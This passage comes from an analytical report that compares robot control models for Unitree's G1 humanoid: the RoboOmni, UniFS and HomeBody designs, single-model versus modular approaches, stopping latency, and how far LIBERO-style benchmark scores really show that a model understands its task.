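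These systems also show how much adaptation a general robot model needs. Without further training, GR00T N1.7 completed none of the twelve subtasks in *Fiatlux*. Its score, which includes partial credit, was 0.088, compared with 0.086 for a robot that was set to hold its starting posture. Human operators completed eight of the subtasks but did not manage the four that involve climbing.

Another developer's model card, *GR00T-N1.7 Unitree-G1*, reports a success rate of about zero on the G1 before further training. After further training on one chore, picking up an apple, walking left and putting it on a plate, the model succeeded in seven of ten simulated attempts. At 95 percent confidence, that supports a success rate above about 39 percent. NVIDIA's *GR00T-N1.7-ApplePnP-V1* (2026) lists 402 demonstrations by human operators for a similar chore, without walking, on a real G1.

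A developer could easily end up with a separately trained copy of the model for each chore. If OminiA-0.3 does every chore in the video with the same weights, that is a useful achievement, even with a separate controller and hundreds of demonstrations for each chore.

The large model can run on a computer separate from the robot. In NVIDIA's *VLA Inference* guide, a computer with a graphics processor runs GR00T N1.7 and the robot supplies the camera images. TANGO similarly runs the VLA on a server and SONIC on the G1's own computer. But a model of this size can also run on a board small enough for a robot. Jetson AI Lab's *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor* reports cutting the time for one prediction from 125 to 39.9 milliseconds, which allows about 25 predictions a second.

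OminiA-0.3 may run entirely on the robot or depend on a server. The difference would matter in someone's home, because a robot that depends on a server needs a safe way to behave when the connection fails. If the server is outside the home, sound and pictures from a bedroom would also leave the house.

### UniAct and the delay after a new command

The large model in *UniAct* produces movement in much the same way as a chatbot produces text. It adds one motion token after another, each standing for a short piece of movement, and a decoder turns the tokens into joint angles. To make a limited vocabulary of tokens, the developers compress recorded movements and round the results:

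token values = round(tanh(z) × L)

Here z is the compressed movement, a list of numbers, and L sets how many values each number can take. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. With L = 4, for example, every value becomes a whole number from −4 to 4.

Rounding forces a strange or noisy movement towards one the robot can already do. When the developers added noise and timing errors to reference movements, the controller could follow 95.4 percent of them with the tokens, compared with 76.2 percent without. But the tokens also made the controller less precise, increasing the average position error on clean movements from the training set by about 15 percent. That hardly matters for a dance, but it could matter when the robot has to fit a plate between two prongs.

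The large model runs on a server and streams the movement to the robot. The robot caches the incoming data and reads from the cache every 20 milliseconds, so a brief network delay does not interrupt the motion. *UniAct* reports a delay of 264 milliseconds between a new command and the robot's response with an H100, a data-centre processor. The delay was 340 milliseconds with an RTX 5090 and 461 milliseconds with an RTX 4090, both consumer graphics cards. The claim of a response in under half a second is based on these figures.

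Most of that time seems to go on waiting for enough tokens. The first token takes only 14.1 milliseconds on the H100, and the network adds 33.5. But the decoder starts only when it has a full group of tokens, and a group of 16 would explain the total:

16 × 14.1 + 0.98 (decoding) + 3.49 (controller) + 33.5 (network) ≈ 264 milliseconds

The same calculation gives 340 and 461 milliseconds for the other two processors. The group size of 16 is inferred from these figures, but it fits all three totals. If that size is right, filling the group accounts for 85 to 91 percent of the delay. Smaller groups would make the robot respond sooner but leave it with less movement in reserve when the server or network slows down.

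UniAct's delay would not apply directly to OminiA-0.3, because UniAct measures it from a text command. A robot that takes spoken commands must first recognise the words and judge whether the speaker has finished.

### Stopping in the middle of a chunk

Similar delays determine how quickly a robot can stop after hearing the word "stop". Suppose a model outputs chunks of 16 commands and the robot carries out 30 a second, so each chunk lasts 16 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.53 seconds. Suppose also that the system needs 0.3 seconds to recognise the word and the arm needs 0.2 seconds to slow down. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe OminiA-0.3.

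stopping time = recognition + wait for remaining commands + braking

| What happens to the remaining commands | Wait | Stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| The robot discards them | None | 0.50 s |
| The robot finishes the current chunk | 0 to 0.53 s | 0.50 to 1.03 s |
| The robot finishes the current chunk and one more that is ready | 0.53 to 1.07 s | 1.03 to 1.57 s |

In the second row, the wait depends on when the word comes and averages about 0.27 seconds. A hand moving at 20 centimetres a second would travel up to 11 centimetres further than if the robot had discarded the chunk, and up to 21 centimetres further in the third row. The extra distance is harmless with a cushion, but beside a person in bed it could mean that the hand touches them instead of stopping short.

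An arm can usually discard its remaining commands and stop where it is, but a robot in mid-step has to put its foot down first. Discarding commands is also harder when a model prepares the next chunk while the robot is still moving. To avoid a jerk between chunks, Li and colleagues trained TANGO to treat the first few commands as already fixed and to plan the rest around them. TANGO's server makes a new prediction every half second, so if an instruction arrives just after one has started, the model may not take it into account for almost another half second.

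The immediate halt that RT en Español reported could mean that the model discards its remaining commands or that it issues them in very short chunks. A small separate program could also detect only the word "stop" and freeze the arm without using the model. That would be sensible engineering, but it would add a second module. Saying "a little lower" instead of "stop" while the bed is moving would help test for such a program, because it could not respond to any other words.

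## Tests of one model against separate modules

Unitree presents its use of one model for hearing, reasoning and movement as its main advance, but no known test compares OminiA-0.3 with a modular system on the same chores. The closest experiments use robot arms, and they suggest that a single model works slightly better than separate modules when people give direct commands. The benefit may be much larger when a request depends on tone of voice or on who is speaking, but the tests of such requests also favour the single model in other ways.

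### What a transcript leaves out

A speech recogniser keeps the words and discards the rest of the recording. *RoboOmni* (Wang, Fu et al., 2025) illustrates the loss with families eating hot pot. A father asks whether to add shrimp or beef balls, and his daughter says "the shrimp" in a tone of distaste. Someone reading only the transcript would think she wanted the shrimp. In another scene, a mother asks for a little of what she likes, and the robot has to recognise her voice to know whose favourite to add. A third family wants the fish balls added when the doorbell rings, but the transcript doesn't include the ring. When two people talk at once, a recogniser may also miss what one of them says or run their words together.

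Engineers could recover some of this in a modular system by adding one program that labels the speakers and another that recognises household sounds. The transcript-based systems in the *RoboOmni* tests had neither, so the tests compare a model that processes sound with models that receive plain text.

### RoboOmni: conversation and movement in one sequence

Robot recordings rarely include family conversation, so Wang and colleagues created it. They started with 74,645 recordings from Open-X Embodiment, a public collection of robot movements with short instructions such as "put lid on pot or pan". GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rewrote each instruction as a conversation in which a family discusses the task without ordering the robot to do it, then added a question from the robot and a reply. Speech synthesisers read the scripts in 5,096 voices, and the researchers mixed in interruptions,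 doorbells and kitchen noise. The resulting dataset, OmniAction, has 141,162 episodes, each pairing a conversation with camera images and arm movements. Human checkers agreed in 98.7 percent of cases that a listener could work out the intended task.

The conversations come in six types. In four, the deciding clue is tone, the speaker's identity, overlapping speech or a sound such as a doorbell. For these, the developers told GPT-4o to write scripts that are ambiguous when read as text. The other two types are ordinary conversations between two or three people that end with someone clearly stating what they want. This mixture is good for testing whether a robot uses sound, but it does not reflect how often people at home speak ambiguously.

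RoboOmni has a Perceiver, a Thinker, a Talker and an Executor. The Thinker and Talker are like those of Qwen3-Omni but are based on the small Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The Perceiver encodes images, sound and earlier dialogue for the Thinker. The Talker lets the robot ask whether to add the egg dumplings. Once somebody agrees, the Thinker produces action tokens, and the Executor decodes them into seven numbers for each movement: three for the hand's change in position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

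An unofficial summary of the conference paper on the site PaperNotes, *RoboOmni*, gives the training rule. The vocabulary contains 2,048 action tokens alongside the usual word tokens, and the model learns to predict both in the same way:

loss = −average of Σ log p(zₖ | X, z₁ … zₖ₋₁)

Here X is the encoded input, zₖ is the correct next token (a piece of a word or of a movement), and p is the probability the model gave that token. With natural logarithms, a correct token given a probability of 90 percent adds 0.11 to the loss, and one given 10 percent adds 2.3. Training on movement errors adjusts the same weights that process the sound, so the network can learn to retain tone of voice because it helps predict where the hand should go. In a system with a separate recogniser, movement errors cannot improve the transcription in this way.

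Wang and colleagues compared RoboOmni with four VLAs that take text, in work presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Each of the four received either an exact transcript or one from Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser. The tests used synthetic voices and LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. NORA was the strongest of the four VLAs overall.

| Task group (success, %) | NORA, exact transcript | NORA, Whisper transcript | RoboOmni, sound |
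|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 49.8 | 56.5 | 93.0 |
| Goal | 12.5 | 16.3 | 85.8 |
| Object | 6.3 | 13.8 | 84.0 |
| Long | 32.3 | 51.0 | 79.5 |
| Average | 25.2 | 34.4 | 85.6 |

The averages for NORA are calculated from the four rows. The paper gives an average of 25.9 percent for NORA with Whisper, which doesn't match its own figures and makes RoboOmni's lead look larger than it was.

RoboOmni still leads by about 50 points, but the loss of tone and background sound cannot explain most of that gap. With exact transcripts, NORA succeeded about 25 percent of the time both in conversations that are ambiguous on paper and in ordinary ones, where the words should be enough. It even did better with Whisper's transcripts than with exact ones. The gap more likely arose because NORA had learned from short commands and could not find the task in a conversation, whereas RoboOmni had trained on thousands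 of such conversations.

A second test supports this reading. People recorded direct commands for the same four groups of tasks. RoboOmni succeeded 76.6 percent of the time, and π0, working from Whisper's transcripts, succeeded 73.8 percent of the time. On the long tasks, π0 beat RoboOmni by 79 percent to 75. π0 had averaged about 6 percent in the conversation test, but evidently it could do the tasks, even from imperfect transcripts, when the commands were direct. The requests in Unitree's July video are also direct, such as the one for the blue box from the third level, so a separate speech recogniser would probably have worked nearly as well there.

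Wang and colleagues also tested modular systems with a planner that turns a conversation into a command. The planner, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, processed the sound and wrote instructions for the text-based VLAs. RoboOmni beat all of these combinations on all six types of conversation. The developers think the combinations did worse because the planner failed to tell speakers apart and because it wrote commands that the VLAs, which had not been trained with it, could not carry out.

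But the planner was weak and had not been trained on OmniAction. In a separate test of recognising what people wanted, it scored 27.8 percent, while RoboOmni, which uses the same network as its backbone, scored 88.9 percent. GPT-4o scored 55.6 percent working only from transcripts, and a larger Qwen model that processed the sound directly scored 50 percent. Stronger reasoning therefore made up for some of the information lost by leaving out the sound, and models that reason far better than GPT-4o now exist. All four scores are multiples of one-eighteenth, so the test may have contained as few as 18 conversations.

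Removing information from RoboOmni's input is a cleaner test because the network stays the same. According to PaperNotes, accuracy fell to 50.6 percent without tone and speaker identity, and to 11.1 percent without any audio. Tone and speaker identity seem to matter, at least in conversations designed to depend on them.

RoboOmni was also faster, taking 0.49 times as long per prediction as Whisper and OpenVLA together on one RTX 4090 graphics card. Wang and colleagues give only this ratio, not the delay in seconds. They attribute the saving to skipping transcription, which took up most of the modular system's time. But a robot needs to transcribe a request only once, and it makes many predictions while carrying it out. If transcription took more than half of the time, the modular system's later predictions would be about as fast as RoboOmni's.

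The developers also tested RoboOmni on a real WidowX 250S tabletop arm, using speech from ten volunteers. PaperNotes reports a success rate of 73.9 percent, against 52.2 percent for the best system with a speech recogniser, and attributes 57.4 percent of the failures to handling. By these figures, about 15 in 100 attempts failed because of handling errors and about 11 because the robot misunderstood. A G1 also has to walk and balance, which gives it more ways to fail physically, so better listening would probably raise its overall success rate by less than it would the arm's.

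A different paper with the same name, *RoboOmni*, appeared at ICML in 2026. It describes a model that also produces actions as tokens and runs about 27 times faster than earlier unified models. That speed comparison doesn't show how unified models compare with modular ones.

### UniFS: slow and fast layers in one network

Large networks are slow, so many developers pair one that runs one to five times a second with a small one that runs 20 to 50 times a second. The small network uses outdated information about the scene if the large one runs too rarely, but the pairing saves little time if the large one runs often.

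Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *UniFS*, propose running different layers of one backbone at different rates. They divide the layers into five groups. The first recalculates its output at every step, and the deeper groups do so every 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps:

output of group k at step t = a new calculation if t is a multiple of nₖ, otherwise the stored result

If the groups are equally large, the average amount of work per step is

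(1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) ÷ 5 ≈ 0.39

or about 2.6 times less than running every layer every time. The measured gain was smaller. The average delay fell from 36.5 to 17.8 milliseconds, a speed-up of 2.1 times.

Slowing the deeper layers with no other change cut success on LIBERO from 95.8 to 70.3 percent, and on the long tasks from 93.6 to 28.4. The action head builds a movement in stages, and its last stages used the output of the deepest layers, which was now the most out of date. Sun and colleagues reversed the order, so that the rough first draft of a movement draws on the slow, deep layers and the final corrections draw on the fast, shallow ones. This brought success back to 94.3 percent. Training every stage to predict the movement, not only the last, raised it to 98.3.

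The baseline, VLA-Adapter, already joined a backbone and an action head, so the 2.5-point gain is not over a modular system. GR00T N1, which uses a slow and a fast module, scored 93.9 percent, but it also differs in its backbone and training. Top LIBERO scores also leave little room for improvement. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) had reported 98.7 percent four months earlier, which undercuts the UniFS developers' claim to the best result.

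On a real Franka arm, UniFS picked up objects in 75 percent of attempts and stacked them in 60 percent, both comparable to the version without staggered updates. It succeeded half the time at a harder task, swapping two cubes between containers, which requires keeping track of which cube has already been moved. Sun and colleagues argue that the stored outputs act as a short-term memory, but they give no baseline for this task. The gain in speed is therefore better supported than the gain in accuracy.

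UniFS makes a single network for the G1 a little more plausible. Its average delay is shorter than the 20 milliseconds between joint targets in the G1 controllers described earlier, though its slowest predictions take 32.6 milliseconds. But its language backbone has only half a billion parameters, and it controls an arm that doesn't have to balance. The design could also delay a reaction to new instructions. After somebody says "no, the blue one", up to 15 more predictions could pass before the deepest layers update, or about 0.27 seconds if the predictions run without a pause. Software could force all the layers to refresh when a new instruction arrives, but Sun and colleagues didn't test a change of instruction.

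### HomeBody: GPT-6 directing a G1 through separate skills

*HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford and Caltech, uses separate modules instead of a single model to control Unitree's own G1 robot. It removes the VLA between the reasoning model and the robot's skills. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, examines the camera images and calls separate programs for navigating, picking up and placing objects, and opening drawers. 雷峰网's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」* describes this as a programming interface to the robot. The robot navigates using stored knowledge of the room and guides its hand using live camera images. Each skill reports its outcome, so Astra can try again or change its plan.

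The robot first explores the kitchen with a phone camera, a depth camera and LiDAR, choosing its viewpoints with Astra's help. Astra then uses the recordings to build a simulated copy of the kitchen. Huh and colleagues call the kitchen "previously unseen" because they did not train the system on data from it, but the robot had explored it before receiving its tasks.

The paper describes two tasks. In one, the G1 gathers coffee bags on the kitchen island and throws away milk and orange juice cartons. In the other, somebody has forgotten their medicine, which is out of sight in a drawer. Astra finds the drawer in its stored images. The robot hooks the handle with its right hand, walks backward to open the drawer, takes out the medicine and hands it over. It then throws away a carton with its left hand. The medicine task is harder than the one in some accounts of Unitree's video, where the robot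 fetches a box from an open shelf.

No success rates or failure counts have been found for either task, so HomeBody has the same weakness as the July video. The clips give some idea of its limits. One shows the robot opening a drawer after a retry. Another, in which it takes an object out of a drawer, starts at 14 times normal speed. 智东西's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) remarks on the robot's slowness and notes that it never rummages for anything. It is unclear how much of the delay comes from Astra's reasoning and how much from slow movement.

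Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which language models control a simulated G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times, keeps only its own notes and code, and then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The scores therefore reflect how well a model generalizes, which a film of one kitchen cannot measure.

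### Context, interruption and repair

The best argument for a single model is shared context. If somebody says "not that one" while the G1 is reaching for a medicine box, the same network has the words, the tone and the current view of the hand. A modular system can respond equally well only if its parts pass on enough information, including how far the hand has moved. RoboOmni's results support this argument for ambiguous conversation, although there are doubts about its baselines. UniFS processes no sound, and HomeBody's two tasks don't isolate the effect of splitting the system.

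Faster interruption is a weaker argument for a single model. None of the three projects reports how long a robot takes to stop or change course after a spoken correction. RoboOmni's shorter delay per prediction might help, but a modular robot could also halt quickly with a separate "stop" detector, as described earlier. The single model's advantage would be in handling corrections that need interpretation.

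Separate modules are easier to inspect than a single network. If HomeBody brings the wrong carton, an engineer can check which object Astra selected and whether the picking program reported success. When one network produces both the choice and the movement, the cause is harder to find. RoboOmni partly addresses this by asking before it acts, so the user can correct a misunderstanding before the arm moves, but this does not help with a bad grasp.

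Separate modules are also easier to repair. An engineer can improve the drawer program and test it on drawers, while retraining a shared network for drawers might change how it handles plates. Sun and colleagues warn that their changes to the backbone may interfere with what it had already learned. HomeBody's developers can also replace Astra with a newer model. *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that works with both a tabletop arm and a wheeled robot, keeping the same interface to the planner and changing only the physical skills. But such a robot can do only what its library of skills allows, which may be why HomeBody doesn't rummage.

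The division between single models and separate modules is rarely complete. *XBot-Omni* (2026) presents an omni-modal model for speech and gesture, but a separate adapter converts its movements for each type of robot. The *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni Technical Report* (2026) lists speech as future work.

The three main projects differ too much for their results to rank the two approaches:

| | RoboOmni | UniFS | HomeBody |
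|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | Simulated arm and real WidowX arm | Simulated and real Franka arms | Real G1 |
| Tasks | Tabletop tasks from conversation or direct commands | Tabletop tasks from text | Two tasks across a kitchen |
| Compared with | VLAs that receive transcripts | VLA with all layers at one rate | No rival system |
| Result | 85.6% against 34.4% in conversation; 76.6% against 73.8% with direct commands | 98.3% against 95.8% in simulation; no clear gain on the real arm | Filmed successes |

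A fair test would run both designs on the same G1, with the same balance controller and training recordings, and give them the same chores in rooms neither had seen. If OminiA-0.3 takes in sound directly, Unitree could answer part of the question with much less work by giving the model transcripts instead of audio and counting how many chores it still completes.

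## Published results for Unitree's two earlier models

Unitree released code and weights for the two UnifoLM models that came before OminiA-0.3, so outsiders can test them directly. It published videos of UnifoLM-WMA-0, a world model, but no measurements. UnifoLM-VLA-0, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, got a near-perfect score on a simulated benchmark, but Unitree published no success rates for it on a real robot.

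### UnifoLM-WMA-0: predicting what the camera will see

Unitree built the world model by further training a video generator on Open-X Embodiment, the public collection of robot recordings that RoboOmni's developers also used. Given a picture and a written instruction, the model generates a video of a robot carrying out the instruction. Its code builds on DynamiCrafter, an older open video generator that produces a short clip by removing noise over many steps, much as flow matching turns noise into an action chunk.

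In simulation mode, the model also receives a series of robot movements and predicts what the camera would show if the robot made them. A developer could use this to train a robot policy without a robot. Unitree trained the model for this on five of its own datasets and shows the generated clips beside the real recordings, including some of longer tasks. Over a long task, the model has to build on its own earlier predictions, so a small error, such as a block one centimetre out of place, can grow. Unitree gives no figure for how quickly the generated videos diverge from the real ones.

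In decision-making mode, the model predicts the next few moments and passes information about them to the action head. Unitree's videos of real robots show the predicted frames in a small window. The company has not published a comparison of the same robot's successes with and without the predictions, which would measure whether they help. It has also published no such comparison for a policy trained on generated data.

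Learning to predict video has improved a robot model outside Unitree. *Kairos* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that predicts both video and robot movements. When its developers trained only the part that produces movements, the model succeeded in 65.8 percent of a set of simulated arm tasks. Training it to predict video as well raised this to 89.0 percent. Most of the benefit came from this training, since generating the future video while the robot acted, which is closer to Unitree's decision-making mode, added only another 1.8 points.

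*Kairos* also lists the only outside score found for WMA-0, on the robot portion of PAI-Bench, a test of video generators. Half of the score is for visual quality, and the other half comes from questions about each video's content, such as whether the right thing happens. WMA-0 scored 71.4 overall, the lowest of 15 entries. Its visual quality score, 75.9, was about the same as the other entries' scores, but its content score was 66.9, and the next lowest was 76.3.

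Some of this weakness may come from DynamiCrafter, the model WMA-0 was built from. In *PAI-Bench* (2025), which covers more than robots, DynamiCrafter came last of eight generators in a comparison that included human ratings. The robot test also gives WMA-0 a text description instead of a series of movements, so it doesn't measure how well the model works as a simulator.

### How Unitree built UnifoLM-VLA-0

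Unitree further trained VLA-0's backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on spatial tasks: outlining objects, locating them in three dimensions, predicting movement paths and splitting a chore into steps. The company reports that the resulting model, UnifoLM-VLM-0, clearly beats the original Qwen model on three tests of spatial understanding. It also describes the model as competitive with Google's Gemini-Robotics-ER 1.5 when the Google model answers without reasoning first.

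Unitree got the roughly 340 hours of robot data by cleaning a larger set of open recordings. The model was trained on this data to predict action chunks. It was also trained on forward dynamics, which means predicting the result of an action, and inverse dynamics, which means working out which action led from one scene to the next. WMA-0 also performs forward dynamics in simulation mode, so the two projects have that idea in common, though they may not share code.

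Unitree then added an action head but doesn't describe its type on the project page. In its code notes, Unitree credits NVIDIA's GR00T, whose action head uses flow matching, and OpenVLA-OFT, an academic VLA that predicts each chunk directly. According to the notes, the model runs on a server, which receives observations from the robot and returns actions. The backbone has 8 billion parameters. The licence listed on the model card forbids commercial use, so a company could study VLA-0 freely but would need separate permission to sell a care robot that runs it.

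### Twelve tasks on the G1

Unitree trained VLA-0 on twelve datasets recorded with the G1, one for each task. Judging by their names, the robot stacks blocks, puts something in a bag, erases a board, clears a table, packs a pencil box, pours medicine, packs table-tennis balls, prepares fruit, organises tools, folds a towel and wipes a table. In the twelfth, two robots clear a table together.

Unitree says one set of weights completes all twelve tasks reliably, even under external disturbances, but it doesn't give success rates or the number of attempts, or describe the disturbances. As with the July video, the evidence is footage of a robot doing tasks it was trained on. Unlike the model in that video, VLA-0 can be downloaded, so another laboratory with a G1 and the right hands could measure how often it fails, though no such independent trial is known.

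### A score of 98.7 percent on LIBERO

For LIBERO, the simulated benchmark in the RoboOmni and UniFS tests, developers usually report results on four groups of ten tasks. As *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) explains, Spatial changes the layout of the objects, Object changes the objects themselves, and Goal changes what the robot has to do in the same scene. Long combines these changes in tasks with several stages. Unitree published these success rates, in percent:

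| Task group | UnifoLM-VLA-0 | OpenVLA-OFT | GR00T N1.6 | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 99.0 | 97.6 | 97.7 | 98.8 | 96.8 |
| Object | 100 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
| Goal | 99.4 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 95.8 |
| Long | 96.2 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 85.2 |
| Average | 98.7 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 94.2 |

The usual test has 500 attempts per group, which is consistent with VLA-0's scores all being multiples of 0.2 percent. If Unitree followed the usual test, VLA-0 failed 27 of 2,000 attempts, including 19 on the Long tasks. OpenVLA-OFT's average would mean about 58 failures in as many attempts. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

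Differences in set-up might explain it, however, because Unitree took its rivals' figures from papers and project pages instead of running the models itself. Set-up can make a large difference. π0, for example, scores 94.2 percent in Unitree's table, but *How Much of Your VLA is kNN* (Grachev, LaRocque and Moured, 2026) reports 71.9 percent for a publicly available version.

Much of VLA-0's score also seems achievable without Unitree's special training. *LIBERO Evaluation*, from the open-source VLA project StarVLA, reports 95.4 and 96.1 percent for Qwen2.5-VL with two standard action heads. VLA-0 scores about three points higher, and that gap may come from Unitree's spatial data, its robot data and any other differences between the projects.

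Unitree released two sets of VLA weights that share a backbone and a method. One was trained on Unitree's own G1 recordings and worked on the G1. The other, which scored 98.7 percent on LIBERO, was trained on LIBERO data for a different robot in a simulator.

### Why copying is nearly enough

Developers normally train on demonstrations of the same LIBERO tasks they later test, although the task groups sound like tests of generalization. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations, and the test starts from a fixed set of similar positions. *APT* (2026), which reports a score of 96.1 percent for its own model, describes LIBERO as mainly a measure of performance under familiar conditions.

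Grachev and colleagues tested how far a robot could get by copying. They stored about 137,000 moments from the demonstrations, each with the actions that followed it. At every step, their program compared the current situation with the stored ones, picked the 13 closest (each from a different demonstration) and averaged their actions:

action chunk = Σ αᵢ × Aᵢ, where αᵢ = exp(−dᵢ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(−dⱼ/τ)

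Here Aᵢ is the action chunk that followed stored moment i, and dᵢ is the difference between that moment and the present one. The weights αᵢ add up to 1 and are largest for the closest matches. The constant τ sets how much more weight closer matches get.

The program used ready-made networks to compare images and instructions, but nobody trained it to control a robot. It succeeded 91.7 percent of the time. Its 99.8 percent success rate on the Object tasks leaves almost no room for a trained model to do better. The Long tasks are more informative because copying succeeded 81.4 percent of the time there, compared with a reported 96.2 percent for VLA-0.

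This doesn't prove that VLAs copy, but Grachev and colleagues found that the movements of five out of eight VLAs were closer to the program's predictions than new human demonstrations were. The eight did not include VLA-0.

Small networks can do well too. *MINERVA* (2026) describes a model with about one million parameters, roughly one eight-thousandth the size of VLA-0's backbone. The model receives a task number instead of an instruction and succeeds about 95 percent of the time. Its success rate fell to 46 percent on a version of the benchmark with altered scenes.

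### LIBERO-Plus: the same tasks with something changed

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made that altered version, LIBERO-Plus, by changing the original tasks in seven ways to produce 10,030 new ones. They then trained a second version of OpenVLA-OFT, the model closest to VLA-0 in Unitree's table, on more than 20,000 recordings from varied scenes.

| What changed | OpenVLA-OFT, success (%) | After training on varied scenes (%) |
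|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 56.4 | 92.8 |
| Arm's starting pose | 31.9 | 30.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 79.5 | 85.8 |
| Lighting | 88.7 | 94.9 |
| Background | 93.3 | 93.9 |
| Image noise | 75.8 | 89.3 |
| Extra or moved objects | 74.2 | 77.6 |
| All tasks | 69.6 | 79.6 |

OpenVLA-OFT had scored 97.1 percent on the original tasks. Other models lost more. π0 fell from 94.2 to 53.6 percent, and UniVLA fell from 95.2 to 42.9 percent. Fei and colleagues call some of the changes modest, which is debatable. They moved the camera 15 to 75 degrees around the scene and up to twice as far away, much more than an accidental bump would move it. But a walking humanoid routinely sees furniture from that range of angles.

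The fairly good result for reworded instructions was misleading. OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object tasks hardly changed when the researchers gave it no instruction. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. It had apparently learned which object to pick up in each scene and made little use of the instruction. In a home, a robot with this fault could bring the red medicine box when someone asked for the blue one.

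Moving the target object also reduced several models' performance much more than adding clutter around it did. The researchers conclude that the models had memorised positions.

### Newer models and harder tests

Models have improved on LIBERO-Plus since 2025. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 percent for a model trained only on the standard demonstrations, and 85.7 percent for π0.5. The best *Kairos* result is 90.8 percent, after further training on LIBERO-Plus. But the copying program by Grachev and colleagues succeeded on 82.4 percent of a sample of 420 altered tasks, ahead of seven of the nine VLAs they tested, so even a good LIBERO-Plus score is only moderate evidence that a model understands its task.

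Models find it harder to cope when the task itself is rearranged. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that models scoring over 90 percent on LIBERO nearly collapsed when objects changed places or the task changed slightly. *HarnessPAI* (2026) repeated two of these tests with the stronger π0.5, whose score fell from 96.9 percent to 39.7 percent with swapped positions and 30.1 percent with changed tasks. ASPIRE, an agent that writes and corrects its own robot programs, scored 77 and 67 percent. This suggests that, for now, a system built from separate skills may cope better with rearranged scenes than a single trained network.

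*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is the test most relevant to Unitree's term "disturbance-resistant", because some of its changes happen while the robot is working, such as an object moving or something blocking the camera's view. These changes lowered the success rates of 17 models by an average of 26.5 percentage points. The best model, LingBot-VA, fell from 98.5 to 81.8 percent. In the category that includes moved objects and moved destinations, π0.5 succeeded 60.5 percent of the time and GR00T N1.7 41.7 percent. The researchers also saw models reach for an object after it had been taken away.

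Small differences between robots matter less than large ones. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) alters the hardware set-up at five levels of severity. Average success fell from 93.2 to 91.4 percent at the first level and to 50.9 percent at the fifth.

VLA-0 has no known score on any of these harder tests, although its LIBERO weights are public and a laboratory could run them in a simulator. Few people seem to have tried. Unitree's Hugging Face page showed about 70 recent downloads of those weights at the end of May 2026. VLA-0 would probably score lower on LIBERO-Plus than on LIBERO, as every comparable model has. The size of the drop is hard to guess, since models that scored above 95 percent on LIBERO have lost from about 10 points to more than 50.

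### What OminiA-0.3 had to add

| | WMA-0 | VLA-0 | OminiA-0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Text | Text | Speech |
| Spoken replies | None reported | None reported | Yes, in the video |
| Walking between places | None reported | None reported | Yes, in the video |
| Real-robot evidence | Videos | Videos of 12 kinds of task | One video |
| Success rates from Unitree | None | Simulation only | None |
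| Public weights | Yes | Yes | No |

Speech may have been the easier addition, since Unitree could have connected a speech recogniser and a synthesiser to VLA-0's existing backbone. Walking is a bigger step, because VLA-0's tasks keep the G1 at a table. Unitree's public whole-body recordings include about 427,000 frames of loading plates into a dishwasher and 157,000 of picking up a pillow. At 30 frames a second, a common rate for such recordings, that is about four hours and one and a half hours respectively. If Unitree trained OminiA-0.3 on this material, the model in the July video may have learned each chore from a few hours of recordings.

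Unitree could have built OminiA-0.3 the way it built VLA-0, with a spatially trained Qwen backbone and one set of weights for many tasks, but it hasn't confirmed this. If OminiA-0.3 processes sound directly, it can't use the same backbone unchanged, because Qwen2.5-VL accepts only text, images and video. Humanoid.Guide links OminiA-0.3 to the company's earlier work on world models and object handling, but the link is based on the shared UnifoLM name, which isn't evidence of a shared design.

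## Published results for Unitree's September 2026 models

Within two months of the July video, Unitree announced a model for household chores, the reasoning model it is built on, and a separate model for robot fighting. The household model, UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, is the closest in function to OminiA-0.3, since it also makes a G1 walk around a room and handle objects. Unitree has disclosed far more about the household model's design than about OminiA-0.3's, but not how often the household model succeeds. The published scores are for the reasoning model, UnifoLM-ER-1-4B, and measure how well it interprets pictures.

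### Predicting only what will change

WLA stands for world-language-action. *World-Language-Action Model for Unified World Modeling, Language Reasoning, and Action Synthesis*, from a separate project by Yang, Liu and colleagues, uses the same term for models that predict the next subtask in words, a picture of the intended result, and the robot's movements. An important difference is that Unitree's model doesn't generate the whole future picture.

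Unitree trained WLA-1.0 to predict only the regions of an image that will change, because generating whole images takes a lot of computing, according to 电科技. A 512 by 512 image has about 262,000 pixels, and most show background. When a robot folds a towel, almost nothing changes except the towel, the patch of table it uncovers and the robot's own arms.

To prepare the training data, Unitree compares pictures from before and after a movement using optical flow, a method that estimates how far each point in the image has shifted. If a point moves u pixels across and v pixels down, then

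shift = √(u² + v²)

In the simplest version of the method, points with a shift near zero are background and the rest form the changed region. In 智东西's example of a robot packing a phone, the changed region covers the arm, the phone and the place where they meet, but not the table. A compression network then converts the region into a fixed number of tokens from a learned vocabulary. The model learns to predict these tokens from the current picture and either a description of the task or the movement the robot is about to make.

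This saves effort on the background but could miss changes that involve little visible motion, such as a pan getting hot. When the robot walks, its camera moves and nearly every point in the picture shifts, so the software has to separate the camera's motion from that of the objects. It is unclear how Unitree does this. The company doesn't appear to have compared the robot's success with and without the predictions, so it is unknown how much they help.

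### Movement as tokens, then as commands

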